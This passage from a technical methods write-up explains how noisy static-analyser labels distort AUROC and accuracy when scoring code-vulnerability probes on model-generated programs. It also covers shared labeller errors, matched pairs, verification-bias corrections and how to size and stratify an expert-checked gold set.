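| 50% | 44% | 66.5% | 0.336 | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| 75.7% (A.S.E 2.0) | 52% | 63.2% | 0.243 | 0.622 | 0.573 |
| 90% | 57% | 61.3% | 0.121 | 0.560 | 0.536 |

The first row uses roughly the vulnerability rate in PrimeVul. At that rate, only about 6 in 100 flagged programs are truly vulnerable, so nearly every pair of programs compared for AUROC is two secure programs, and even a perfect probe has a measured AUROC close to chance. Its measured accuracy is still the highest in the table, because most programs are secure and the analysers correctly label 73% of those. Someone who looked only at accuracy might therefore think the labels work best on this test set, although they lower AUROC the most here.

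AUROC figures from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, even if one labeller with constant error rates produced all the labels. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would show 0.534 on a test set where half the programs are vulnerable, while a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would show only 0.514 on one where 3% are. In practice, the labeller's error rates also change between test sets, which makes comparison harder still.

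The probe's measured sensitivity also depends on the vulnerability rate. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, scored against a reference with 0.9 for both. If their errors are independent, the same classifier and reference give an apparent sensitivity of 0.50 when 10% of the items are positive and 0.68 when 30% are (our arithmetic from those settings).

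### Balancing the test set

Researchers often balance a test set by drawing equal numbers of flagged and passed programs. This does not change the expected AUROC, which depends on the labels only through their PPV and NPV. Random draws preserve the PPV of the flagged programs and the NPV of the passed programs. In the notation of Menon and colleagues, the share of positive labels is a free parameter that does not appear in the AUROC formula.

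Balancing the labels changes measured accuracy, because the share of correct labels becomes the average of PPV and NPV. The effect is small in A.S.E 2.0, where the analysers already flagged 52% of the programs. A perfect probe's measured accuracy falls from 63.2% to 62.2%. At a vulnerability rate of 3%, the same balancing would lower it from 72.6% to 52.4%, and a probe with a true accuracy of 80% would drop from 63.6% to 51.4%.

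A test set balanced in this way also doesn't contain equal numbers of truly vulnerable and truly secure programs. In the 3% case, only about 4% of its programs would be vulnerable. Drawing equal numbers of each would raise the attenuation factor from 0.048 to 0.336, but a researcher would need to know the true labels to do this.

### Which comparisons survive

Published work on probes often compares one layer with another, or a probe with a simple baseline. If both are scored by AUROC on the same programs and labels, the law multiplies their distances from 0.5 by the same factor. This factor is positive for any labeller better than chance, so the better of the two keeps the higher expected score.

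However, the gap between them shrinks by that factor. Two probes with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.573 and 0.549, so a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.024. On 1,000 programs, half of them flagged, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.018, so the worse probe could easily score higher by chance. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of programs, so detecting the smaller gap as reliably as the original takes roughly 17 times as many programs.

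Accuracy offers no such protection when the labeller makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and 60 are secure, and a cautious labeller flags 10 of the vulnerable programs and none of the secure ones.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Secure programs passed | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
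| True accuracy | 84% | 73% |
| Matches on the 10 flagged programs | 9 | 4 |
| Matches on the 30 vulnerable programs that the labeller passed | 3 | 18 |
| Matches on the 60 secure programs | 48 | 57 |
| Measured accuracy | 60% | 79% |

Probe A is much better at finding vulnerable programs, but the labeller marks most of those programs as safe, and A is scored as wrong on nearly all of the mislabelled ones. Probe B marks most programs as safe, as the labeller does, so its measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy, even though its errors are independent of the labeller's. When the errors are independent, measured AUROC cannot exceed true AUROC for a probe that is better than chance.

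Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's sensitivity and specificity, still ranks A above B. Its true values are 85% for A and 67.5% for B, and the measured values are 73.3% and 61.7%. The attenuation factor of 0.667 shrinks both distances from 50%, exactly as it would for AUROC. Menon and colleagues also prove that balanced error is essentially the only weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates that keeps a straight-line relation to its true value under every pattern of contamination they consider.

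A.S.E 2.0 ranked 13 methods of choosing context for a model by the security of the resulting code, once by exploits and once by static analysis. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.56 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), and lopsided errors may have affected the comparison. With the method ProCC-Multi, 14.9% of attempts worked and resisted the exploit, and 50.2% worked but were exploitable. With Source-sink, the figures were 18.1% and 43.1%. If, for every method, the analysers passed 73% of the working programs that resisted the exploit and 40% of those that were exploitable, and every program they passed counted as secure, ProCC-Multi would score slightly higher than Source-sink, at 31.0% to 30.5% (our arithmetic), because it produced more exploitable programs for the analysers to miss.

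The analysers did favour ProCC-Multi, but they also favoured CodeGuarder, which would get only 29.1% under the same assumption. Constant error rates therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement. The analysers' tendency to pass code that merely contains defensive patterns may explain the rest, because it would make their errors depend on the method.

#### Cut-offs and training

The cut-off that makes a probe most accurate on noisy labels may not make it most accurate on the true labels. In the running example, the analysers flag a program whose true chance of being exploitable is η with probability 0.60η + 0.27(1 − η), which exceeds one half only when η is above about 0.70. A probe that learned these flagging probabilities perfectly and used the usual cut-off of 0.5 would therefore classify programs with a 65% chance of being exploitable as not exploitable.

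Menon and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give the correct cut-off as (1 − miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2, which is about 0.435 here. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler method, which sets the cut-off so that the share of items flagged equals the true share of positives. Estimating that share from the labels in A.S.E 2.0 would give 52%, when it should be 76%.

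The law is also a weaker guarantee for training than for testing. If training could maximise AUROC directly, noisy labels would lead to the same best probe as clean ones, given enough data. But training usually minimises a smoother loss function in its place. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that with some of these losses, noisy labels add terms that depend on the probe and can change which probe has the lowest loss. They recommend symmetric losses, for which the penalties for a score and its opposite always have the same sum. The logistic loss, the cross-entropy loss used for linear probes, is not symmetric.

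### Matched pairs

The win rate within matched pairs follows a simpler rule. A label error in a pair usually means that the function and its repaired version do not differ in security. The commit may have been a cleanup of code that was already secure, or a failed fix that left both versions vulnerable.

Let *W* be the probe's win rate on genuine pairs and *q* the share of pairs with no real difference. If the probe's scores are unrelated to which version carries the "vulnerable" label in an empty pair, it wins half of those, and

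observed win rate = (1 − q)W + q/2.

If a fifth of the pairs are empty, a probe that gets 90% of genuine pairs right has a measured accuracy of 82%, and a perfect probe has 90%. The formula has the same form as the AUROC law, with 1 − q as the attenuation factor. It doesn't include the vulnerability rate, because every pair has one function from before the fix and one from after, however rare vulnerable functions are in the project.

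The cap can be low for datasets built from commits. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi estimated that 20% to 71% of labels were wrong. If each wrong label produced an empty pair, a perfect probe's win rate would be between 64.5% and 90% (our arithmetic). A high observed win rate also limits the share of pairs that can be empty. Under this formula, and ignoring sampling error, Melo and colleagues' 87% win rate implies that at most 26% of their pairs were empty.

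The formula assumes that the probe wins half of the empty pairs, which can easily be false. Many fixes add a check, so repaired functions tend to be longer. If the empty pairs follow the same pattern, a probe that reacts to length could win most of them without detecting any vulnerability. Checking each pair with an exploit, as Yu and colleagues did for CASE-Bench, is safer and should leave very few pairs that are empty with respect to the target weakness.

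### Programs that are ambiguous even with perfect labels

All these caps are for a probe that would be perfect on clean labels. Such a probe may be impossible, because the code may not contain enough information to show whether a function is vulnerable. Suppose half of the functions in a test set have an 80% chance of being vulnerable, given everything visible in the function, and the other half have a 20% chance. The best possible probe gives the first group a high score and the second a low one. A random vulnerable function is in the first group with probability 0.8, and a random secure function is in the second with probability 0.8. The probe therefore orders 64% of pairs correctly and ties on 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.80. Its accuracy is also 80%, and neither figure could be higher even if the labels were perfect.

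Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the general formula for this ceiling and methods to estimate it. If η and η′ are the chances that two randomly drawn items are positive, and θ is the overall share of positives, the best achievable AUROC is

1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ)),

where E stands for the average over pairs. They also work out what happens when someone adds label errors on top. If each label has a probability ν of being replaced by a random one, and the random labels have the original share of positives, the distance between the ceiling and 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 1 − ν. This is the AUROC law again, applied to the best possible probe.

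This kind of ambiguity seems common in security. For each of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks, two experts judged where the information needed for a secure solution could be found. The task description and the file being edited were enough for 38 tasks, 99 needed code from elsewhere in the project, and 8 needed more than the relevant project code. These counts are consistent with what Risse and colleagues found for functions taken out of context. They do not set an upper limit on probe performance, because a probe reads finished code, and code with no check at all may be easy to recognise as unsafe.

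One of the tasks comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system. Before the fix, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. Some of the programs generated with general security advice checked that the user was logged in, which did not stop an attacker with an account. The project required a specific permission, but only a different file showed this. The same login check would be enough in a project where every user may edit records. A probe given only the function cannot distinguish these two cases, however good the labels are.

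*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) uses "noise" only for errors that the labelling process adds to existing uncertainty about the true label. It also shows that, for some noise that varies from item to item, the scorer that ranks items best on noisy labels also ranks them best on clean ones. This holds if labelling errors are most frequent where the true label is most uncertain and two further conditions are met. The result covers only the best possible scorer, so two imperfect probes may still be ordered differently on noisy and clean labels.

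The label-error cap and the ambiguity ceiling combine to limit measured AUROC. If the best achievable AUROC in the running example were 0.80, the highest expected AUROC for any probe against the analysers' labels would be 0.57, below the label-error cap of 0.62. Better labels could raise the measured figure to at most 0.80. To go higher, the probe would need more of the program as input, such as the function's callers or the project's permission rules.

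## When the probe repeats the labeller's mistakes

The caps on measured scores in the running example, 63.2% for accuracy and 0.62 for AUROC, hold only when the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the analysers'. Suppose a probe reproduces the analysers' verdict on all 28,984 programs. It has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1.0 when measured against the analysers' labels, but it is exactly as good as the analysers when measured against the exploit verdicts. It flags 60% of the exploitable programs and passes 73% of the rest. Because it gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of those shares, 0.665.

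A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors would show only 0.57 on the same labels. Anyone who used the analysers' labels to choose between the two would pick the worse probe by a wide margin. (The exploit verdict again stands in for the true label, and we calculated the figures derived from the cross-table ourselves.)

### Four comparisons behind one AUROC

The two verdicts divide the programs into true positives (TP, flagged and exploitable), false positives (FP, flagged but resistant to the exploit), false negatives (FN, passed but exploitable) and true negatives (TN, passed and resistant). The sum over four kinds of pair that gave the AUROC law also holds for shared errors, once we leave open the chances that independence fixed:

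measured AUROC = PPV·NPV·P(TP > TN) + PPV·(1 − NPV)·P(TP > FN) + (1 − PPV)·NPV·P(FP > TN) + (1 − PPV)·(1 − NPV)·P(FP > FN).

Here P(TP > TN) is the chance that a random true positive gets a higher probe score than a random true negative, with ties counted as half.

The table gives the four chances for three probes. The first two are each right on 80% of the programs in each class, and both have a true AUROC of 0.80. The first makes its errors independently of the analysers. The second repeats the analysers' errors as often as its 80% accuracy allows. It misses 4,389 exploitable programs and wrongly flags 1,408 resistant ones, and the analysers made the same error on every one of these programs. The third is the exact copy.

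| Comparison | Weight | 80% probe, independent errors | 80% probe, shared errors | Exact copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TP above TN | 0.323 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TP above FN | 0.551 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| FP above TN | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| FP above FN | 0.080 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Measured AUROC | | 0.573 | 0.826 | 1.000 |
| True AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.665 |

All four chances rise when the probe shares the labeller's errors, but for different reasons. The second and third rows compare programs with the same true status, so a value above 0.5 there doesn't show that the probe can tell vulnerable code from secure code. In the fourth row the labels reverse the true order, so a good probe should have a low value. More than half of the gain from 0.573 to 0.826 comes from the second row, because over half of all the comparisons are between two exploitable programs.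 Santilli and colleagues argue in an appendix that, in general, errors in the same direction as the score raise all four chances and errors in the opposite direction lower them.

A probe with a measured AUROC of 1.0 could have a true AUROC anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89. True AUROC compares exploitable programs with resistant ones, which gives four kinds of comparison: TP with TN (weight 0.438), TP with FP (0.162), FN with TN (0.292) and FN with FP (0.108). If every flagged program scores above every passed one, the probe ranks all the TP-TN pairs correctly and all the FN-FP pairs wrongly. The other two kinds compare programs with the same label. Measured AUROC doesn't include those comparisons, so the probe could rank all, some or none of them correctly.

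### When measured accuracy is too high

Measured accuracy counts a prediction as correct when the probe repeats a labelling error and as wrong when it avoids one. It is therefore higher than true accuracy exactly when the probe repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes.

The analysers mislabel 10,679 programs, so a probe would have to repeat at least 5,340 of those errors for its measured accuracy to exceed its true accuracy. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% makes only about 5,797 mistakes, so it would have to share about 92% of them with the analysers. Its measured accuracy is 43.2% if it shares none of its mistakes, 57.9% if its mistakes are independent of the analysers' and 83.2% if it shares them all. With labels this poor, moderate sharing mainly offsets part of the downward bias in measured accuracy.

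If a probe clearly exceeds either cap for independent errors, it shares errors with the analysers or the estimated error rates are wrong. A score below the caps does not rule out shared errors.

Better labels limit the inflation, which can never exceed the labeller's error rate. If a labeller were right on 95% of each class, the same probe would score between 75% and 85%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the older test detects half of all infections and never gives a false alarm. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is also 80%. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%.

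In a second comparison in that study, with a different older test, the bias changes direction as the errors become more correlated. The new test's measured sensitivity is 51.0% with independent errors, 66.8% with a correlation of 0.4 in both groups of patients, and 78.6% with a correlation of 0.7. Its measured specificity rises from 87.0% to 93.5% and then 98.3%, while the true value is 90% (our arithmetic from the first comparison). At the strongest correlation, the measured sensitivity is nearly right, but the measured specificity is eight points too high.

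Knowing the labeller's sensitivity and specificity is not enough to correct for shared mistakes. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated a test that was right 80% of the time in each class and a reference that was right 90% of the time. In one scenario, both were wrong on 7% of patients, where independent errors would give 2%. The test would then agree with the reference on 84% of patients (our arithmetic), although it was right on only 80%. As expected, every correction method compared performed poorly when errors were dependent, because the methods assume independence.

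### How a probe comes to share errors

A probe learns a labeller's mistakes most directly by training on its output. A static analyser's output is a fixed function of the code it reads, so its mistakes follow patterns that a probe can learn. Testing on new programs doesn't expose the problem if the same analyser labels them, and more training data makes the probe match the analyser more closely. The match will usually be incomplete, because an analyser may trace data through files that the probe never sees.

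Suppose an analyser flags every Python call that contains `shell=True`. This setting passes a command to the system's shell, which is dangerous if an attacker controls part of the command. The analyser has no rule for file paths. It then labels these two lines:

```python
subprocess.run("df -h", shell=True)
open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

The analyser flags the first line, which always runs the same harmless command. It passes the second, which lets a visitor read files outside the reports folder if `name` comes from a web form. A probe that had learned only to associate `shell=True` with the label "vulnerable" would get both programs wrong, but it would be scored as correct on both because its answers match the analyser's labels.

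Function length could have a similar effect. A long function gives an analyser more places to find a match, so secure long functions may get more false alarms than secure short ones. If the probe's score also rises with length, the probe and the analyser will share those errors, even if the probe wasn't trained on the analyser's labels.

Having many programs for the same task in a dataset, as in A.S.E 2.0, creates another risk. If the analysers nearly always miss the flaw in one task's programs, and a researcher splits the programs randomly into training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise the task and predict "secure". Keeping all programs for a task in the same set prevents this. Splitting by project is safer still, because one project may contribute many similar tasks.

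A language-model judge may share errors with a probe if the judge and the probed model come from the same family, since similar training could give them similar weaknesses. The risk is greatest when they are the same model, because the judge then computes its verdict from hidden states much like those the probe reads. Santilli and colleagues raise this concern for uncertainty scores in question answering. They expect judges' low error rate to limit the effect, but did not measure it. Judges of code security have had much higher error rates in some studies, so this expectation may not hold for them.

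The probe's errors can also be negatively correlated with the labeller's. A probe that is unusually good at finding missing permission checks will disagree with an analyser that misses them, so its measured score will be lower than the independent-error formulas predict. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* points out that independence is especially hard to assume when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon or process.

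### Whether more data corrects the ranking

A probe trained on labels with code-dependent errors can still learn the right order, under conditions that Menon and colleagues set out in their 2016 paper. Let η be the true chance that a program is vulnerable, *m* the labeller's chance of missing it if it is, and *r* the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Both *m* and *r* may vary from program to program. The labeller then flags the program with probability

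η̄ = (1 − m)η + r(1 − η).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the labels recovers the order given by η̄. This is the correct order if η̄ rises whenever η does, which the paper proves under four conditions:

- For every program, *m* + *r* is below 1, so the label carries some information.
- *m* and *r* depend on the program only through a score that rises with η.
- Both error rates are highest where η is near one half and fall towards either end.
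- The difference *m* − *r* never increases as the score rises.

Constant error rates satisfy all four conditions. For the rates in A.S.E 2.0, the paper's bound implies that a probe within 0.01 of the best possible AUROC on the analysers' labels is within about 0.041 of the best possible true AUROC (our arithmetic). Menon and colleagues consider noise that meets these conditions reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items.

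Static analysers are a worse fit, because their errors depend on the type of weakness and on which rules they have. In one invented group of programs, the code joins strings into a database query, and half of the programs are vulnerable. The analyser flags 90% of the vulnerable programs and 70% of the secure ones, which is 80% of the group. In a second invented group, a web page changes records without a visible permission check, and 80% of the programs are vulnerable. The analyser flags 10% of the vulnerable programs and 2% of the secure ones, which is 8.4% of the group.

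A probe trained on these labels will rank the first group far above the second, although the second is more often vulnerable. More data will only reinforce the wrong order. The example breaks the third condition because the miss rate rises from 10% to 90% as η moves away from one half, and it breaks the fourth because *m* − *r* rises too. If an analyser has no rule for the weakness that a group of programs may contain, *m* is 1 and *r* is 0 for that group, which breaks the first condition, and the labels contain no information about which of those programs are vulnerable.

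Linear probes have a further difficulty. The paper notes that label errors can change which *linear* scorer is best, because noisy items count for less in training. In one experiment, the researchers flipped labels in a set of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly near the boundary between the two digits. A linear model trained by ridge regression was right on 99.6% of correctly labelled test images when almost no labels were flipped, but on only 82.6% when 39.5% were flipped. Even this favourable kind of error reduced accuracy substantially, though the model stayed well above chance.

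### Labels that reorder methods

A.S.E 2.0 provides the best evidence that security labels can change a ranking, although it ranks 13 methods of choosing context rather than probes. Its static and exploit rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.56. If there are no ties, about 17 of the 78 pairs of methods swap places when the labeller changes (our arithmetic). ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while Source-sink and ClaudeCode-Ret, in which a coding agent selects the context, did better under the exploits.

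Constant error rates could not explain CodeGuarder's position, which probably reflects the kind of code it produces. CodeGuarder gives the model general security advice taken from vulnerability databases. On the OpenEMR task, this led to the inadequate login checks and to programs that shut out legitimate staff by requiring administrator rights. Yu and colleagues also found that 9.4% of attempts with the two security-aware methods (CodeGuarder and Source-sink) produced code that called a relevant safeguard but was still exploitable, compared with 4.0% for methods designed to make code work. An analyser will pass such code if it detects the safeguard but not that it is the wrong one or runs too late.

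Sharing a tool with the labeller does not guarantee a better score. Source-sink uses CodeQL and Joern to choose context, yet it scored higher against the exploits than against the verdicts of CodeQL and Joern. It uses the tools' generic models but not the labelling queries, which may be why sharing the tools gave it no advantage.

Santilli and colleagues traced a similar reordering to the length of the text. They tested eight scores meant to predict whether a language model's answer to a question is correct, and labelled the answers in seven ways. One common score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers tend to look less certain. ROUGE-L F1, a common labeller, measures word overlap with a reference answer and favours short answers. A long correct answer may therefore get both a low-confidence score and the label "wrong", which the evaluation counts as a success for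 the score.

The length of the answer, included as a baseline, was competitive with the real methods under the word-overlap and text-similarity labels but came last when language models judged correctness. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them best, so the good results for length were probably an artefact of the labels. This is much stronger evidence of shared errors than a changed ranking alone, because it identifies the property that the score and the labeller have in common.

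A researcher who tries several labellers and reports only one can benefit from such differences, even unintentionally. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* showed that deliberately picking the labeller that suited each method could improve that method's ranking. Choosing the labeller before looking at any probe scores avoids the problem.

### Checking for shared errors

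The most direct check needs programs that experts have confirmed as secure. The researcher divides them into those the labeller flagged and those it passed, then calculates how often a flagged program scores higher on the probe than a passed one. This is P(FP > TN), and it should be about 0.5 if the errors are independent. For the 80% probe with shared errors, it would be 0.87.

A small sample can hide a real effect. With 100 secure programs, of which the labeller flagged 27, the standard error is about 0.065, so a true value of 0.60 would often look like chance (our arithmetic). Pooling different weaknesses can also hide the effect if the probe shares the labeller's errors on injections but makes opposite errors on permission checks. A high value could mean that the probe copied the labeller's mistakes, but the flagged programs may also contain risky operations with proper guards, which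 a probe could score higher without any copying. The formulas that assume independent errors fail in either case.

The researcher then repeats the comparison among programs that experts have confirmed as vulnerable, which gives P(TP > FN). In A.S.E 2.0, this comparison has a weight of 0.55 in the measured AUROC, against 0.05 for the comparison among secure programs. If only 3% of programs were vulnerable and the analysers' error rates stayed the same, the secure comparison would have a weight of 0.92 and the vulnerable one almost none. P(TP > FN) may be above 0.5 only because some flaws are obvious to both the probe and the labeller. Neither comparison can detect a mistake that the experts share with the labeller, because the program is then in the wrong group.

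A third check is to train the probe on labels from one kind of labeller, such as static analysers, and test it on labels from another, such as exploits. A drop in the score is hard to interpret, because the second labeller may have different error rates or a different definition of "vulnerable". It is better to train one probe on each labeller's output and test both probes on both sets of labels. If the analyser-trained probe scores higher than the other on the analysers' labels but lower on the exploit labels, it has probably learned some patterns specific to the analysers' labels. Each comparison scores both probes on the same labels, so a difference in label quality alone cannot produce this reversal when the errors are independent. The test can still miss errors that both labellers make, so two static analysers with similar rules would be a poor choice.

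Finally, the researcher can train a baseline on surface features alone, such as code length, word counts and arguments like `shell=True`. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the result is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything more. The labels may still be right, because some surface features are good evidence of a flaw, as a call to `gets` is in C. Scoring the baseline against a second labeller helps to show whether the features predict real flaws or the first labeller's mistakes, as it did for answer length. A probe that beats the baseline may still share errors with the labeller through a feature the researcher left out.

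## Building a small expert-checked gold set

A gold set is a small sample of programs that experts have labelled under a written definition. A probe scored on it gets no credit for repeating a static analyser's mistakes, and the same labels show how often the analyser is wrong. With 200 randomly chosen programs, a researcher can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Choosing the wrong programs or labelling them badly can bias the result by more than that. (The worked examples again treat the exploit verdict as the true label, and the figures derived from the cross-table are our arithmetic.)

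### The definition and the sampling frame

The experts need a shared written definition of "vulnerable" before they start, because careful reviewers can reach very different results without one. Three teams checked Devign, a popular dataset of C functions taken from commit history. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi judged about 80% of its labels accurate. Risse and colleagues confirmed 47 of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* confirmed only 24% of a sample of 50. Croft's figure is higher partly because it includes functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often right. Risse and colleagues also point to a difference in definition, since Croft's team accepted the label "vulnerable" for a function that merely calls a vulnerable one and theirs did not.

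For model-written code, the definition should list the weaknesses that count and state which inputs an attacker controls. It also needs a rule for flaws that a programmer could fix in either of two places. Risse and colleagues found functions that were safe only if their callers checked the input, and they attributed the flaw to the called function.

The sampling frame, the list of programs from which the researcher draws the gold set, should cover the same programs as the reported score, such as all working programs in the test set. The researcher should first remove copies of the probe's training programs. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in one older dataset were exact copies of training functions. The figure was still 3.3% in another dataset whose makers had removed duplicates, because their method missed copies that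 differed only in formatting.

### Why passed code needs checking too

If the experts in the running example checked only programs that the analysers flagged, they would find that 87% are exploitable and might conclude that the labels are good. They would miss that 63% of the programs the analysers passed are exploitable too. The last two checks of Devign have this limitation, since both teams sampled only functions labelled vulnerable. Risse and colleagues did examine 90 functions labelled secure, but they asked whether some calling context could make each one vulnerable, not whether it was vulnerable in its own program.

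Checking only a few passed programs creates a different problem, which medical researchers call verification bias, if the researcher pools them with the flagged ones. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 people, a tenth of whom have a disease, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors establish the true status of everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative. Among the people they verify, the test appears to have 98% sensitivity and 47% specificity, because most of the missed cases and correct negatives are left out.

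Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It scales each group back up to its real size. Let *f* be the share of all programs that the analysers flag, *P* the share of checked flagged programs that are vulnerable, and *Q* the share of checked passed programs that are vulnerable. Then

sensitivity = P·f / (P·f + Q(1 − f))

specificity = (1 − Q)(1 − f) / ((1 − Q)(1 − f) + (1 − P)f).

Suppose the experts check 200 flagged programs and 50 passed ones, and find about as many vulnerable programs as the cross-table predicts.

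| | Checked | Found vulnerable | Programs in the whole set | Estimated vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysers flag | 200 | 175 | 15,068 | 13,185 |
| Analysers pass | 50 | 32 | 13,916 | 8,906 |

Pooling the 250 programs would give the analysers a sensitivity of 85% (175 / 207) and a specificity of 42% (18 / 43). The correction gives 59.7% and 72.7%, very close to the 60.0% and 73.0% in the full table.

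The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of programs to check does not depend on whether they are vulnerable. Random selection guarantees this. PPV and NPV need no correction if only the analysers' verdict affects the choice, but de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that they too become biased if other information affects it. For example, a researcher might check the flagged programs that the probe calls secure. If the probe is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the analysers' errors, only 63% of those programs are exploitable, compared with 87% of all flagged programs.

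Even a valid correction is unstable if the experts find few vulnerable programs among those that passed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75. Doctors verified 10% of them, mostly people with high scores. Over 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of corrected AUROCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860. They also describe a published cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case among the verified patients would have cut to 70%.

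The same thing would happen on a test set where 3% of programs are vulnerable. If the analysers' error rates stayed the same, 100 programs they passed would contain fewer than two vulnerable ones on average, and none about 19% of the time. The true sensitivity is 60%, but the corrected sensitivity would be 100% if the experts found no vulnerable programs, 71% if they found one and 56% if they found two.

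### Stratifying by label and probe score

A researcher can often learn more from the same number of labels by dividing the programs into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. The table is for the 80% probe with independent errors, with 50 programs sampled from each combination of verdicts.

| Analysers | Probe | Programs | Checked | Found vulnerable | Probe right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
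| Flag | Vulnerable | 10,914 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Flag | Secure | 4,154 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Pass | Vulnerable | 8,050 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Pass | Secure | 5,866 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The probe is right on 145 of the 200 checked programs, or 72.5%, but this underestimates its accuracy because the sample contains too many programs from the small second group. Weighting each checked program by the number of programs it represents raises the estimate to 79.9%. A program in the first row represents 10,914 / 50, or about 218, and one in the second row represents about 83. Weighting also changes the estimated sensitivity from 66% to about 80% and the specificity from 87% to about 80%. The 95% interval for the weighted accuracy is about 4.5 points either way, compared with 5.5 points for a simple random sample of 200.

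AUROC uses the same weights. The researcher weights each pair of one vulnerable and one secure program by the product of the two programs' weights. The weighted AUROC is the share of the total pair weight that comes from pairs in which the vulnerable program scores higher, with ties counted at half their weight. Alonzo calls this method inverse probability weighting. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes correction to cases where the results of up to three tests influenced who was verified, which would cover using both a labeller and a probe to choose which programs experts check.

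A rough pilot probe is good enough for stratifying by probe score, so the final probe needn't be finished first. The weights depend only on each program's chance of selection, so they remain valid for any later probe. A poor pilot may widen the interval, but it doesn't bias the estimate. Every group must have some chance of selection, including the programs that both the pilot and the analysers classify as secure.

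### How many programs to label

For a simple random sample, the standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* programs is √(a(1 − a)/n). With *a* = 0.80 and *n* = 200 it is 0.028, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 5.5 points. AUROC needs a longer formula, from Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. With *A* for the AUROC, n₁ vulnerable programs and n₀ secure ones, the squared standard error is

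[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At the vulnerability rate in A.S.E 2.0, 200 random programs would include about 151 vulnerable and 49 secure ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is then 0.032, so the interval is about 0.06 either way. Researchers can do this calculation before labelling anything. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* used it to judge whether 193 patients were enough for a study of lung failure.

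| Programs labelled | Accuracy of 80% | AUROC of 0.80, 76% vulnerable | AUROC of 0.80, 3% vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±0.09 | ±0.30 |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±0.06 | ±0.22 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±0.04 | ±0.15 |
| 800 | ±2.8 points | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |

The intervals in the last column are wide because a random sample of 200 programs would include only about six vulnerable ones. The values are also rough. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula on forty datasets with DeLong's method, which calculates the error from the scores themselves. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on the datasets with only 8 and 16 positives. When vulnerable programs are this rare, a researcher should oversample the groups likely to contain them, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

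### Several programs from one prompt

These formulas assume that the programs are independent, but programs written from the same prompt often share a design and a flaw. A probe that is right about one of them is then more likely to be right about the others. If the sample has *m* programs from each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two programs from the same prompt, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

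design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of programs by the design effect gives the number of independent programs that would be equally informative. Firouzi and Ghafari labelled 1,080 programs, ten from each of 108 prompts. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,080 programs are as informative as about 196 independent ones. Labelling twenty from each prompt would double the work but raise the equivalent number only to about 206.

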